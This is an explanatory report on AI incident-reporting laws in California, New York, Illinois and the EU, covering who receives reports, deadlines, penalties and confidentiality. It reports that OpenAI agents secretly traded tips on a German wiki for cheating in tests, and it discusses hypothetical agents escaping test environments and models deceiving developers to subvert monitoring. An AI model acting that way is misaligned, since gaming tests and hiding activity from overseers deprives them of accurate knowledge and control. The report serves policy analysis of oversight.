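# Confidential Reporting to Regulators and Public Disclosure in AI Incident Laws

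## What is AI incident reporting, and who can be told?

AI incident reporting is the practice of telling people outside the team that runs an AI system about its failures, so that they can respond, learn or hold someone responsible. The idea comes from older industries, and its use in AI is more recent. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have long filed such reports, some because the law requires it and some by choice. In July 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that only China and the European Union required reporting for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

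The European and American laws direct developers' incident reports to a public authority and largely keep them from everyone else. Whether that is good depends on what the reports are for and who needs to read them to fulfill that purpose.

### Incidents, near misses and thresholds

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or broke a safety boundary in a way that could have caused harm. For example, in December 2025 a robotaxi struck two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, China, and the city then suspended the service. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, in August 2025 a driverless taxi from the American company Zoox crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic. Atherton (2026) lists both events in *AI Incident Roundup*, a digest of new entries in a public catalogue of AI failures.

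Wei and Heim similarly define an incident by its effects, as an event that caused harm or could have, though they add that no definition is generally accepted. They use a separate term, *issue*, for a flaw in a system that no event has yet exposed.

Near misses deserve attention because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 times as many near misses as harmful events. Nobody knows whether the proportions are similar for AI. An AI agent that escapes its test environment without damaging anything is a near miss, and a reporting system that collects only injuries and losses would not record it.

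The *reporting threshold* is the set of conditions an event must meet before the law requires a company to report it. Some American states, for instance, required companies to give notice of stolen personal data but exempted encrypted data. Companies then stayed silent about thefts in which the intruder had also taken the encryption key and could read the data. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari, who found 13.1 percent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches in states that began requiring notice of these thefts.

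A vague threshold also causes trouble. When the US road-safety regulator asked car makers for documents about safety defects without making clear which documents it meant, manufacturers denied that the problems had anything to do with safety. One of them later recalled its cars for those same problems. A very low threshold buries the regulator in trivial reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommends starting with a short, tightly defined list of harms and widening it as reports come in.

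*Mandatory reporting* means that the law requires someone to report an event that crosses the threshold. American hospitals, for example, must tell state agencies about severe incidents. *Voluntary reporting* leaves the choice to whoever knows about the event. The standard example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers use it to report their own mistakes and close calls to the space agency NASA, which has no power over airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with certain exceptions, the aviation regulator may not use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

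Mandatory and voluntary incident reporting often coexist. Mandatory rules mostly cover severe harm, while voluntary channels collect reports of near misses and flaws that fall below the mandatory threshold. Bommasani and colleagues recommend the same combination for AI, with mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users.

### The range of audiences

For about two months in 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki to trade tips on how to cheat in tests that OpenAI was giving them. The public learned of this from Reuters, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders could not tell whether the regulator had known before the journalists did.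 Two members of the US Congress had written to OpenAI after an earlier incident to ask about similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer.

If Ryan's account is right, OpenAI filed a report with a European regulator but did not answer American legislators who had asked it directly. Saying that an incident was reported is therefore useful only if we also say who received the report.

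The narrowest audience for an incident report is a single regulator. A wider audience includes other agencies of the same government, which may have powers or expertise that the regulator lacks. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, for example, takes reports and forwards those about ecological damage to the Environmental Protection Agency and those about railroad accidents to the Federal Railroad Administration. Bommasani and colleagues consider such sharing crucial for AI, which can fail in a hospital or a bank as easily as in a laboratory.

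Legislators can respond to an incident by holding hearings and changing the law. Foreign governments have an interest in an incident when the same system runs in their countries. In nuclear power, countries share incident information through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which collects it from member states and generally expects a country to have a national reporting system before it joins.

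Outside government, the first claim to know belongs to the affected parties, such as an injured person or a company whose servers an AI agent entered. Other developers come next, because their models may have the same weakness. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which a technique for defeating one language model's safeguards also worked on many others. The public is the widest audience and includes voters, journalists and independent researchers, but also competitors and would-be attackers.

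This list runs from the narrowest audience to the widest, and a report can skip steps. If a developer's agent breaks into a company's systems, the developer might warn that company the same afternoon and never write to a legislature. "Confidential" and "public" are the ends of a wide range. A report shared with six agencies and a foreign ministry is still confidential if the public has no right to see it, but far more people can act on it than when only one office had it.

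Researchers who study reporting systems also use "confidential" in a narrower sense, applying it to the reporter's identity rather than the report's contents. Wei and Heim distinguish open, confidential and anonymous systems by who can learn the reporter's identity. A system can protect that identity and still warn others about the danger. NASA's aviation system, for example, withholds the pilot's name but circulates warnings about the hazard the pilot described.

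### Four purposes, and the readers each one needs

Wei and Heim sort reporting systems by two goals, learning and accountability. They observe that few systems achieve both, because people who expect a fine tend not to report their own mistakes. For AI incidents, emergency response and setting the political agenda are worth treating as two further purposes.

Emergency response means stopping harm that is still going on. It requires quickly telling a few parties: the authority that can step in, the owner of the system under attack, and perhaps other developers whose systems have the same flaw. The first notice can be incomplete. Wei and Heim suggest a phased duty for severe AI incidents, in which a company reports soon after discovery and adds the causes later. The general public needs to be told at this stage only when people have to protect themselves, for example by changing a password.

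Incident reports meant to help others learn need more detail and are less urgent. They matter most to people who build and test similar systems, who need to know what caused the incident but usually not which company was involved. If the regulator keeps a report to itself, those people can't learn from it. The regulator could instead send out an anonymised version and keep the original confidential.

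Accountability requires someone who can impose consequences, such as a regulator that can issue fines or a victim who can sue. In principle, then, a confidential report to a strong regulator is enough. But Wei and Heim note that agencies sometimes have reason to avoid soliciting reports that would reflect badly on them, and only a wider audience, such as a legislature or the press, can notice this.

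A problem gets onto the political agenda, the list of things that governments feel obliged to deal with, only if legislators and the public both know about it. Political scientists call a sudden, harmful event a *focusing event* if the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time and it puts a problem on the agenda. An incident that only a regulator knows about cannot be a focusing event, however serious it is.

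### Two positions

The argument for confidentiality is that the public is safer if the regulator gets a full report early than if everyone gets a guarded one late. McGregor (2026), who has spent eight years trying to get companies to share their failures, describes the difficulty in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. An honest, detailed account of what went wrong is what a plaintiff's lawyer would like to find, so the firms that understand AI failures best are the most reluctant to write them down. Some may respond by keeping fewer records. A company that trusts the regulator to keep the report closed, and to put prevention before punishment, can admit what it does not yet know and send the notice before its lawyers and press office have agreed on every word. Confidentiality also protects trade secrets and keeps the details of an unrepaired weakness from people who would exploit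 it.

Supporters of publication argue that a danger kept from the public leads to little change, because a regulator can act only within its existing powers, and if those are too weak, other people need to know enough to demand stronger ones. Bommasani and colleagues accept that reports to government may be confidential, but argue that public transparency makes accountability much more likely because the media, civil society and academic researchers can use the information alongside governments. Publication also lets outsiders check a company's account of its own failure, allows customers to switch to other companies, and gives rival firms a reason to improve. After the wiki incident, OpenAI promised a voluntary framework for disclosing such events. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that this would not go far enough, and called for laws to ensure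 that the public learns of the next incident, whichever company it comes from.

This disagreement is partly about facts, mainly how much more people will report if they are promised confidentiality. The two sides also have different purposes in mind. Someone concerned with an immediate emergency and someone concerned with future legislation can reasonably want different people to read the same report.

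### Legal reports and public databases

Online collections of AI incidents are separate from legal reporting. They list thousands of incidents, drawn mainly from news stories, so they contain what journalists, courts or victims have already made public. Their size doesn't show that secrecy is a minor problem.

The best known is the AI Incident Database, which McGregor began building in 2018. Members of the public submit alleged incidents, and editors screen them and publish the result. Its identification numbers had reached at least 1836 by late November 2026, the highest shown on its *Large language model developers* page, though they are only a rough guide to the total. Stanford University's AI Index counted 362 incidents in the database for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

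The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the other large collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, and uses software to compile it. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards when its newest entries were dated 10 November 2026.

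The tenfold gap between the two collections is partly due to the monitor's definition of "hazard", which covers anything that could plausibly lead to harm. Its hazards from that week include Norway's restrictions on new data centres and a German official's forecast of job losses over the next 15 years, though few people would call either a near miss.

Neither number measures how often AI goes wrong. Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, warns that clusters of entries in it partly reflect what the editors chose to research. A cluster of entries about Kosovo appeared in mid-2026 because Atherton had gone back through the local press. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) treats the monitor's data as a record of news coverage, and tracks which themes gain or lose media attention.

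Developers write legal reports themselves and can draw on internal logs that no journalist has seen. But these reports cover far fewer incidents. McGregor points out that the EU and California laws apply only to the most serious cases, and that nobody has yet built the systems to collect, analyse and distribute such data at scale.

The German wiki incident is one of the few known to have both a public entry and a report to a regulator. It is number 1668 in the AI Incident Database, with an incident date of 24 May 2026, three news reports and a link to the outside researchers' full investigation, all open to anyone. The Commission has OpenAI's own account. If Reuters and the researchers had missed the story, the Commission could still have that account, but there would be no public entry.

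## Which AI incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

Five sets of rules require AI companies to report certain incidents to a government. California, New York and Illinois each have a law for the companies that train the largest models. The EU's AI Act contains two duties, one for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and one for the most capable general-purpose models. US federal law has no equivalent, though members of Congress have drafted bills that would override the state laws.

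### Who has to report in the United States

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) was the first of the three state laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and rewrote it within months. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the new version, which closely follows California's wording, on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 passed the state House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

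As of December 2026, California is the only one of the three states where developers have to report incidents. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

All three laws apply to a *frontier developer*, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take less than two weeks to do that many. The count includes later rounds of training, so a company can't stay under the limit by building up a model in stages.

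The threshold measures the size of the training run, not what the model can do. If a smaller model helped someone attack a hospital, its developer would not have to report it. SB 53 only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models. Training methods also change, so a fixed threshold may no longer match the companies legislators had in mind. To address this, the California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. New York also exempts universities doing academic research, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

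### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three states define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. The Californian version, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has four categories:

1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
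3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

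A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere and from lawful activity by the federal government.

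SB 53 does not make clear how much harm an incident must cause to fall into the catastrophic-risk category. If a model helped someone release a toxin that killed ten people, a catastrophic risk arguably materialised, because the attack could have killed many more. A company's lawyers could equally argue that a risk of more than 50 casualties materialises only when there are more than 50 casualties.

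SB 53's definition of a reportable incident excludes some events that most people would call serious. If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a leading model and nobody has been harmed so far, SB 53 does not require the developer to tell California. The developer also does not have to report an AI agent that escapes from its test environment and breaks into another company's servers, as long as the agent injures nobody, causes no catastrophe and does not deceive the developer.

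SB 53 has a second, wider definition in its chapter on whistleblowers, reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. This definition also includes a theft of weights that leads to property damage and covers models below the computing threshold, but it does not apply to the reports that companies must file.

### Why three of the four categories require harm

SB 53's supporters accepted the harm requirement to win over opponents. Less than three weeks before Newsom signed the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) listed the changes made in response to opposition. One change limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. Others cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress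 opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Supporters had good reason to bargain because Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before.

The requirement is still defensible. A company can check whether an injury occurred, but its engineers and lawyers may disagree about whether there was an "increased risk". The requirement also keeps the list short at the start, as Bommasani and colleagues had advised.

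New York's original RAISE Act shows what the alternative looked like. Counsel Stack's *§ 1420. Definitions* preserves the text that the March 2026 amendment replaced. It required no harm, only "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" from one of four kinds of event:

- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request;
- the theft, escape or accidental release of a model's weights;
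- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a model.

The foreign intelligence service in the example above would probably have triggered a report under this text. But the definition would have been hard to apply, because AI agents routinely take steps that no user asked for, and a company would have had to decide each time whether the behaviour was evidence of something worse. Companies might have reported many trivial events or nothing at all, depending on how cautious they were.

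If developers have to report only after harm occurs, the regulator learns little from near misses. This conflicts with the aim in SB 53's preamble of informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", because a risk has already emerged by the time a model injures someone. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, concludes that California still needs to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

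New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both adopt California's four categories. Developers in all three states will therefore report under a compromise that Californian legislators struck with local opponents in 2025.

### Deceiving the developer

Deception of the developer is the only category that can apply before a model has harmed anyone, so most early warnings would have to be reported under it. A company has to report only if the event meets five conditions.

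The model must use "deceptive techniques", which SB 53 does not define. Falsifying a log or behaving well only when monitored would presumably qualify. A model that openly ignores an instruction, or uses access its developer forgot to restrict, has not clearly deceived anyone.

The model must also direct the deception at its developer. A model that tricks only a customer or a company whose servers it has entered does not qualify.

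A model's deception is reportable only if it serves to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A model that lies about whether its code works has deceived the developer but hasn't necessarily subverted either.

The behaviour must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers regularly test whether their models will deceive them, and without this exception they could have to report every test that elicits deception. The exception depends on the test's purpose, so if a model deceives its developer during a test of its hacking skills, the developer might still have to report it.

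Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". This is the hardest condition to apply because it depends on the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The developer must decide whether an episode that caused no catastrophe makes harm on that scale materially more likely. The developer also makes the first judgment alone, since nobody else may know about the episode.

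It is unclear whether SB 53 requires reporting of incidents like the German wiki incident, in which OpenAI's agents traded tips on how to cheat in the company's tests. One could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI and that its tests are a form of monitoring. If OpenAI did not design those tests to provoke cheating, the exception for evaluations would not apply. The remaining question is whether the cheating pointed to a catastrophic risk. A company could reasonably say that cheating in a test is a long way from killing 50 people. A critic could reply that a developer whose models cheat no longer knows what those models can do, and that a catastrophe might begin this way. SB 53 provides no way to decide between these views.

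### What a report contains and when it is due

Under SB 53, a report must give only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer does not have to explain the cause or what it has done to prevent a repeat. It may file an amended report if it learns more later, but it does not have to.

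New York asks for the same four items, according to New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) also lets the state's regulator consider additional reporting requirements, including information gathered after an incident. Illinois's reporting form must have room for all four items, but the clause setting out the developer's own duty omits internal use.

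The states differ most on speed. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident. New York gives 72 hours, starting when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Hochul had proposed California's terms, but Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators held out for the shorter deadline and the earlier trigger. Illinois also gives 72 hours from when the developer forms a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

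The event that starts the reporting period can matter more than the number of days allowed. Suppose that on 1 June engineers find logs that give them good reason to think a critical safety incident has happened, and investigators confirm it on 22 June. New York's deadline is 4 June, three days after the engineers found the logs. If "discovering" an incident means confirming it, California's deadline is 7 July, 15 days after the confirmation. Under that reading, a company that investigates slowly gets more time to report in California but not in New York.

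All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident puts someone in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt. In that case the report goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police. But this rule covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose a developer learned that someone was using its model to prepare a biological attack that had not yet happened. The event would fit none of the four categories unless the model had also deceived the developer, so these laws would not require the developer to call the police, though it presumably would anyway.

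Each state sends ordinary reports to different agencies. California's go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). An earlier draft of the bill named the Attorney General instead, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). New York's will go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. In Illinois, developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests.

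### What happens to a company that stays silent

California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, 2026), and Illinois uses the same figures. An early draft of the RAISE Act proposed $10 million and $30 million.

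These penalties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including their affiliates. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no civil penalty under these provisions for failing to do so. For any company above the threshold, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A fine of that size is unlikely to deter a company from hiding an incident if it expects a report to drive away customers or invite lawsuits, though the embarrassment of being caught might.

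### The EU's duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers *high-risk* AI systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants, assessing credit or helping to run critical infrastructure. The company that provides the system must report any *serious incident* to the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products) in the country where it occurred.

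Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other event that leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Like most of the American categories, this definition applies only after harm has occurred, but its threshold is far lower. One seriously injured patient is enough, and so is a hiring system that unlawfully rejects women. Harm that the AI system causes indirectly also counts.

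The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that its system caused or probably caused it. Under *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the report is due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of EU law that harms people across several member states.

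A company can send an incomplete report to meet the deadline, but must follow it with a complete one. It must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could obscure the incident's cause. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. The American state laws have no comparable sequence. In California, a developer has met the reporting rule once it files its short statement.

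Under Article 73, providers of medical devices, and of certain systems already covered by equivalent reporting laws, must report only breaches of fundamental rights.

Article 73 may not be in operation yet. The Act's original timetable starts it on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus. These would delay the main high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay would cover the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and without those rules Article 73 has nothing to apply to, even though its own start date would not change. If the amendments became law before 2 August 2026, companies have nothing to report under Article 73 for now; otherwise, the duty already applies.

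The official guidance is also unsettled. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission missed that date and published a draft for public comment in September 2025. Companies can use the draft to see how the Commission was thinking, but they can't treat it as the Commission's final view.

### The EU's duty for general-purpose models

A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic is more likely to report under Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, has systemic risk. Providers must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them, and where appropriate to national authorities. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the delay that the Digital Omnibus proposes for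 high-risk systems does not affect it.

The only deadline in Article 55 is "without undue delay". The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns this into numbers. A company that signs the Code promises to send its first report within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying out its own;
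- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. While the incident is unresolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of the resolution. These reports cover much more than California's. They describe the chain of events, the harm, the company's response, the root cause and any related pattern of near misses the company has noticed.

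The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. A company that has not signed must still obey Article 55, but it can dispute what "undue delay" means. It can also dispute what it must report, because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches.

For companies that signed, the five-day category covers the largest gap in the American laws. If someone steals a frontier model's weights and has not yet used them to hurt anyone, the developer must tell the AI Office within five days but does not have to tell Cal OES.

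The table sets the five duties side by side.

| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, from January 2026 | Harm from weight theft, loss of control or a catastrophic risk; or dangerous deception of the developer | Cal OES | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
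| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Same as California | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Same as New York |
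| EU AI Act, Article 73, start date depends on the Digital Omnibus | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Set by each member state |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, from August 2025 | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; under the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

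A multinational developer might have to file several of these reports for one event. From January 2027, the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois will usually matter more to it than California's 15-day deadline, because an incident that qualifies in one state will nearly always qualify in the others.

### Federal law and the future of the state rules

The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents, though some older rules can happen to cover one. For example, a listed company has to disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material, whether or not AI was involved. Car makers have to report certain crashes involving automated driving.

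Congress has been discussing broader legislation. In July 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described one House bill, H.R. 9925, as potentially the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). In November, Ziosi and colleagues still described the federal government as grappling with the questions that SB 53 tries to answer.

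Some of the proposals would displace the state laws, which lawyers call *preemption*. A valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports one safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that in September senators were negotiating a draft that would also override state AI laws. In return, it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

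A federal law that preempted state incident-reporting rules could extend reporting to all 50 states if it included its own reporting duty. If it only cancelled the state rules, American authorities would have to rely on what developers choose to tell them.

President Donald Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress, a court or a valid federal regulation displaces it.

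The three states would also welcome a federal system. Each law lets a developer comply by following a federal standard instead, if the state has designated that standard as at least substantially equivalent. The standard could be a federal guidance document rather than a statute. For Illinois, it must also require independent audits.

New York requires developers who take this route to send the state a copy of every incident report at the same time as they send it to the federal authorities. California and Illinois do not, so a developer there could meet its state duty without the state receiving a report.

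## Who would learn of a reported incident, and when?

At first, only the officials who receive the report would learn of the incident. In California, New York and Illinois, they may share the report with other parts of government but don't have to, and the public can expect no more than an anonymised yearly summary. EU authorities also keep reports confidential, but EU law requires national authorities to tell the Commission about incidents, and it gives journalists who request a report a slim chance of getting it.

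### What the American exemptions cover

People in the United States have a right to request records from their state government, except those covered by a *public-records exemption*. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act: reports of critical safety incidents, developers' assessments of the risk from using their own models internally, and whistleblower reports.

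SB 53's exemptions cover whole documents, so Cal OES can refuse an entire request for a report without showing that release would harm anyone. If the law had exempted only trade secrets, a journalist could have argued that most of a report contained none and asked for the rest.

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents through the same portal as developers. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page that links to the portal, describes submissions from both groups as confidential. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. An outside researcher who finds something alarming can still publish it, and might get a faster response that way.

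If New York's office sends a report to another government body, that body can also refuse to release it under the state's records law, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois exempts more documents than the other two states, including unredacted audits of developers and the auditors' notes. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly also exempts whistleblowers' reports "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, not Section 30, so it is unclear whether this exemption covers anything.

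The exemptions mention only reports submitted to the designated state offices, so some copies seem to fall outside them. If a developer sent an emergency notice directly to a city police department, the ordinary records rules would apply. Those rules often protect open investigations, but protection would still be least certain for these notices, which concern the most urgent dangers.

A federal agency's copy of an incident report would come under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which state legislators can't change. The act has its own exemption for confidential business information, which would probably cover much of the report. But the federal agency would decide whether the exemption applies, not the state that supplied the copy.

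### Who else in government may see a report

In California, Cal OES or the Attorney General may send an incident report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". The statute does not require either office to share any reports, although CalMatters wrote that legislators and the governor would receive the ones the public cannot see.

Before forwarding a report, the offices must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. SB 53 doesn't set a level of risk at which they must withhold a report, so they can still forward it after considering those risks.

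The clause requires officials to consider the risks of sharing a report carefully, but it doesn't expressly require them to consider the risks of withholding it. Public safety could be a reason to do either. If a model had helped someone make a toxin, seeing the report would help the state health department prepare, but a leak could help another poisoner. A cautious official can avoid the problem by not sharing the report.

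New York's law does more to encourage sharing. Its office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which covers cities, other states and perhaps foreign regulators. The law lists reasons that favour sharing, such as the severity of the incident, continuing risk and the need to coordinate with others. The office must consider telling the state's Attorney General, who can sue developers that break the law. It "may consider" the same four risks as California but doesn't have to. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists wider access to incident reports among the law's advantages over California's. That wider access is for other officials, and a New Yorker who files a records request has no better chance of obtaining a report than a Californian.

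Illinois copied California's list of recipients and its instruction to "strongly consider" the risks. But two Illinois offices receive each report from the start, so neither can suppress a report without the other knowing.

None of the three laws requires an office to pass on the reports it receives. Arnold and Llerena think this wastes the information. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), they argue that a report is only as valuable as the action it leads to, and that an agency with limited authority may be unable to act on it. By the time the agency has the report, the company has already done most of the work of producing it. They concede that sharing has to preserve confidentiality, which gets harder with each extra recipient. California has yet to settle much of this in practice. Ziosi and colleagues list the triage of incident information as one of the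 early design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

### Assessments of internal use

Developers often use their most capable models inside the company before releasing them. All three states therefore require large frontier developers to submit summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A summary could contain a warning long before anything goes wrong. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these assessments public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the switch to confidential summaries among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

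The clauses in California and Illinois that let officials share incident reports do not mention these summaries. Both states also tell the receiving offices to limit access to staff with a "specific need to know". An office could reasonably conclude that it is not allowed to send a summary, even an alarming one, to the federal government. New York expressly allows its office to share the summaries with other government bodies.

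Arnold and Llerena call such restrictions confusing. They expect assessments of unreleased models to be among the most likely sources of information about national security, a subject on which states often lack expertise and the federal government takes the lead. For example, a surprising jump in a model's ability to do AI research might appear in a summary without causing a reportable incident. They think such information is much less useful if it stays in a state agency in Illinois.

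The need-to-know rule could also affect incident reports. It applies to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models", and the incident reporting form includes a question about whether internal use was involved. Officials in California and Illinois have express permission to share incident reports, and that permission probably covers these reports too. But a cautious office might be more secretive about an accident inside a laboratory than one involving a customer, even though outsiders are less likely to hear about the laboratory accident any other way.

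### What the annual summaries contain

Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor its first summary of critical safety incidents on 1 January 2027, and another each year after that. Each summary contains "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents Cal OES has reviewed since the last one. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to publish the summaries, but the office posts its other reports to legislators online, on a page called *Reports to the Legislature*, so the public will probably be able to read them.

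Readers of the summary will not learn which company or model was involved. Cal OES must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything that another law prohibits it from releasing. This is stricter than the rule for sharing a report with another agency, under which officials only weigh these risks. If Cal OES could not describe an incident without exposing a weakness in a developer's defences, it would have to omit the description.

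Cal OES's yearly summary covers reports it has "reviewed", so if a report arrives in December and Cal OES doesn't look at it until January, the incident belongs in the following year's summary. SB 53 sets no deadline for the review. The Attorney General will produce a separate yearly summary of whistleblowers' reports, also starting on 1 January 2027.

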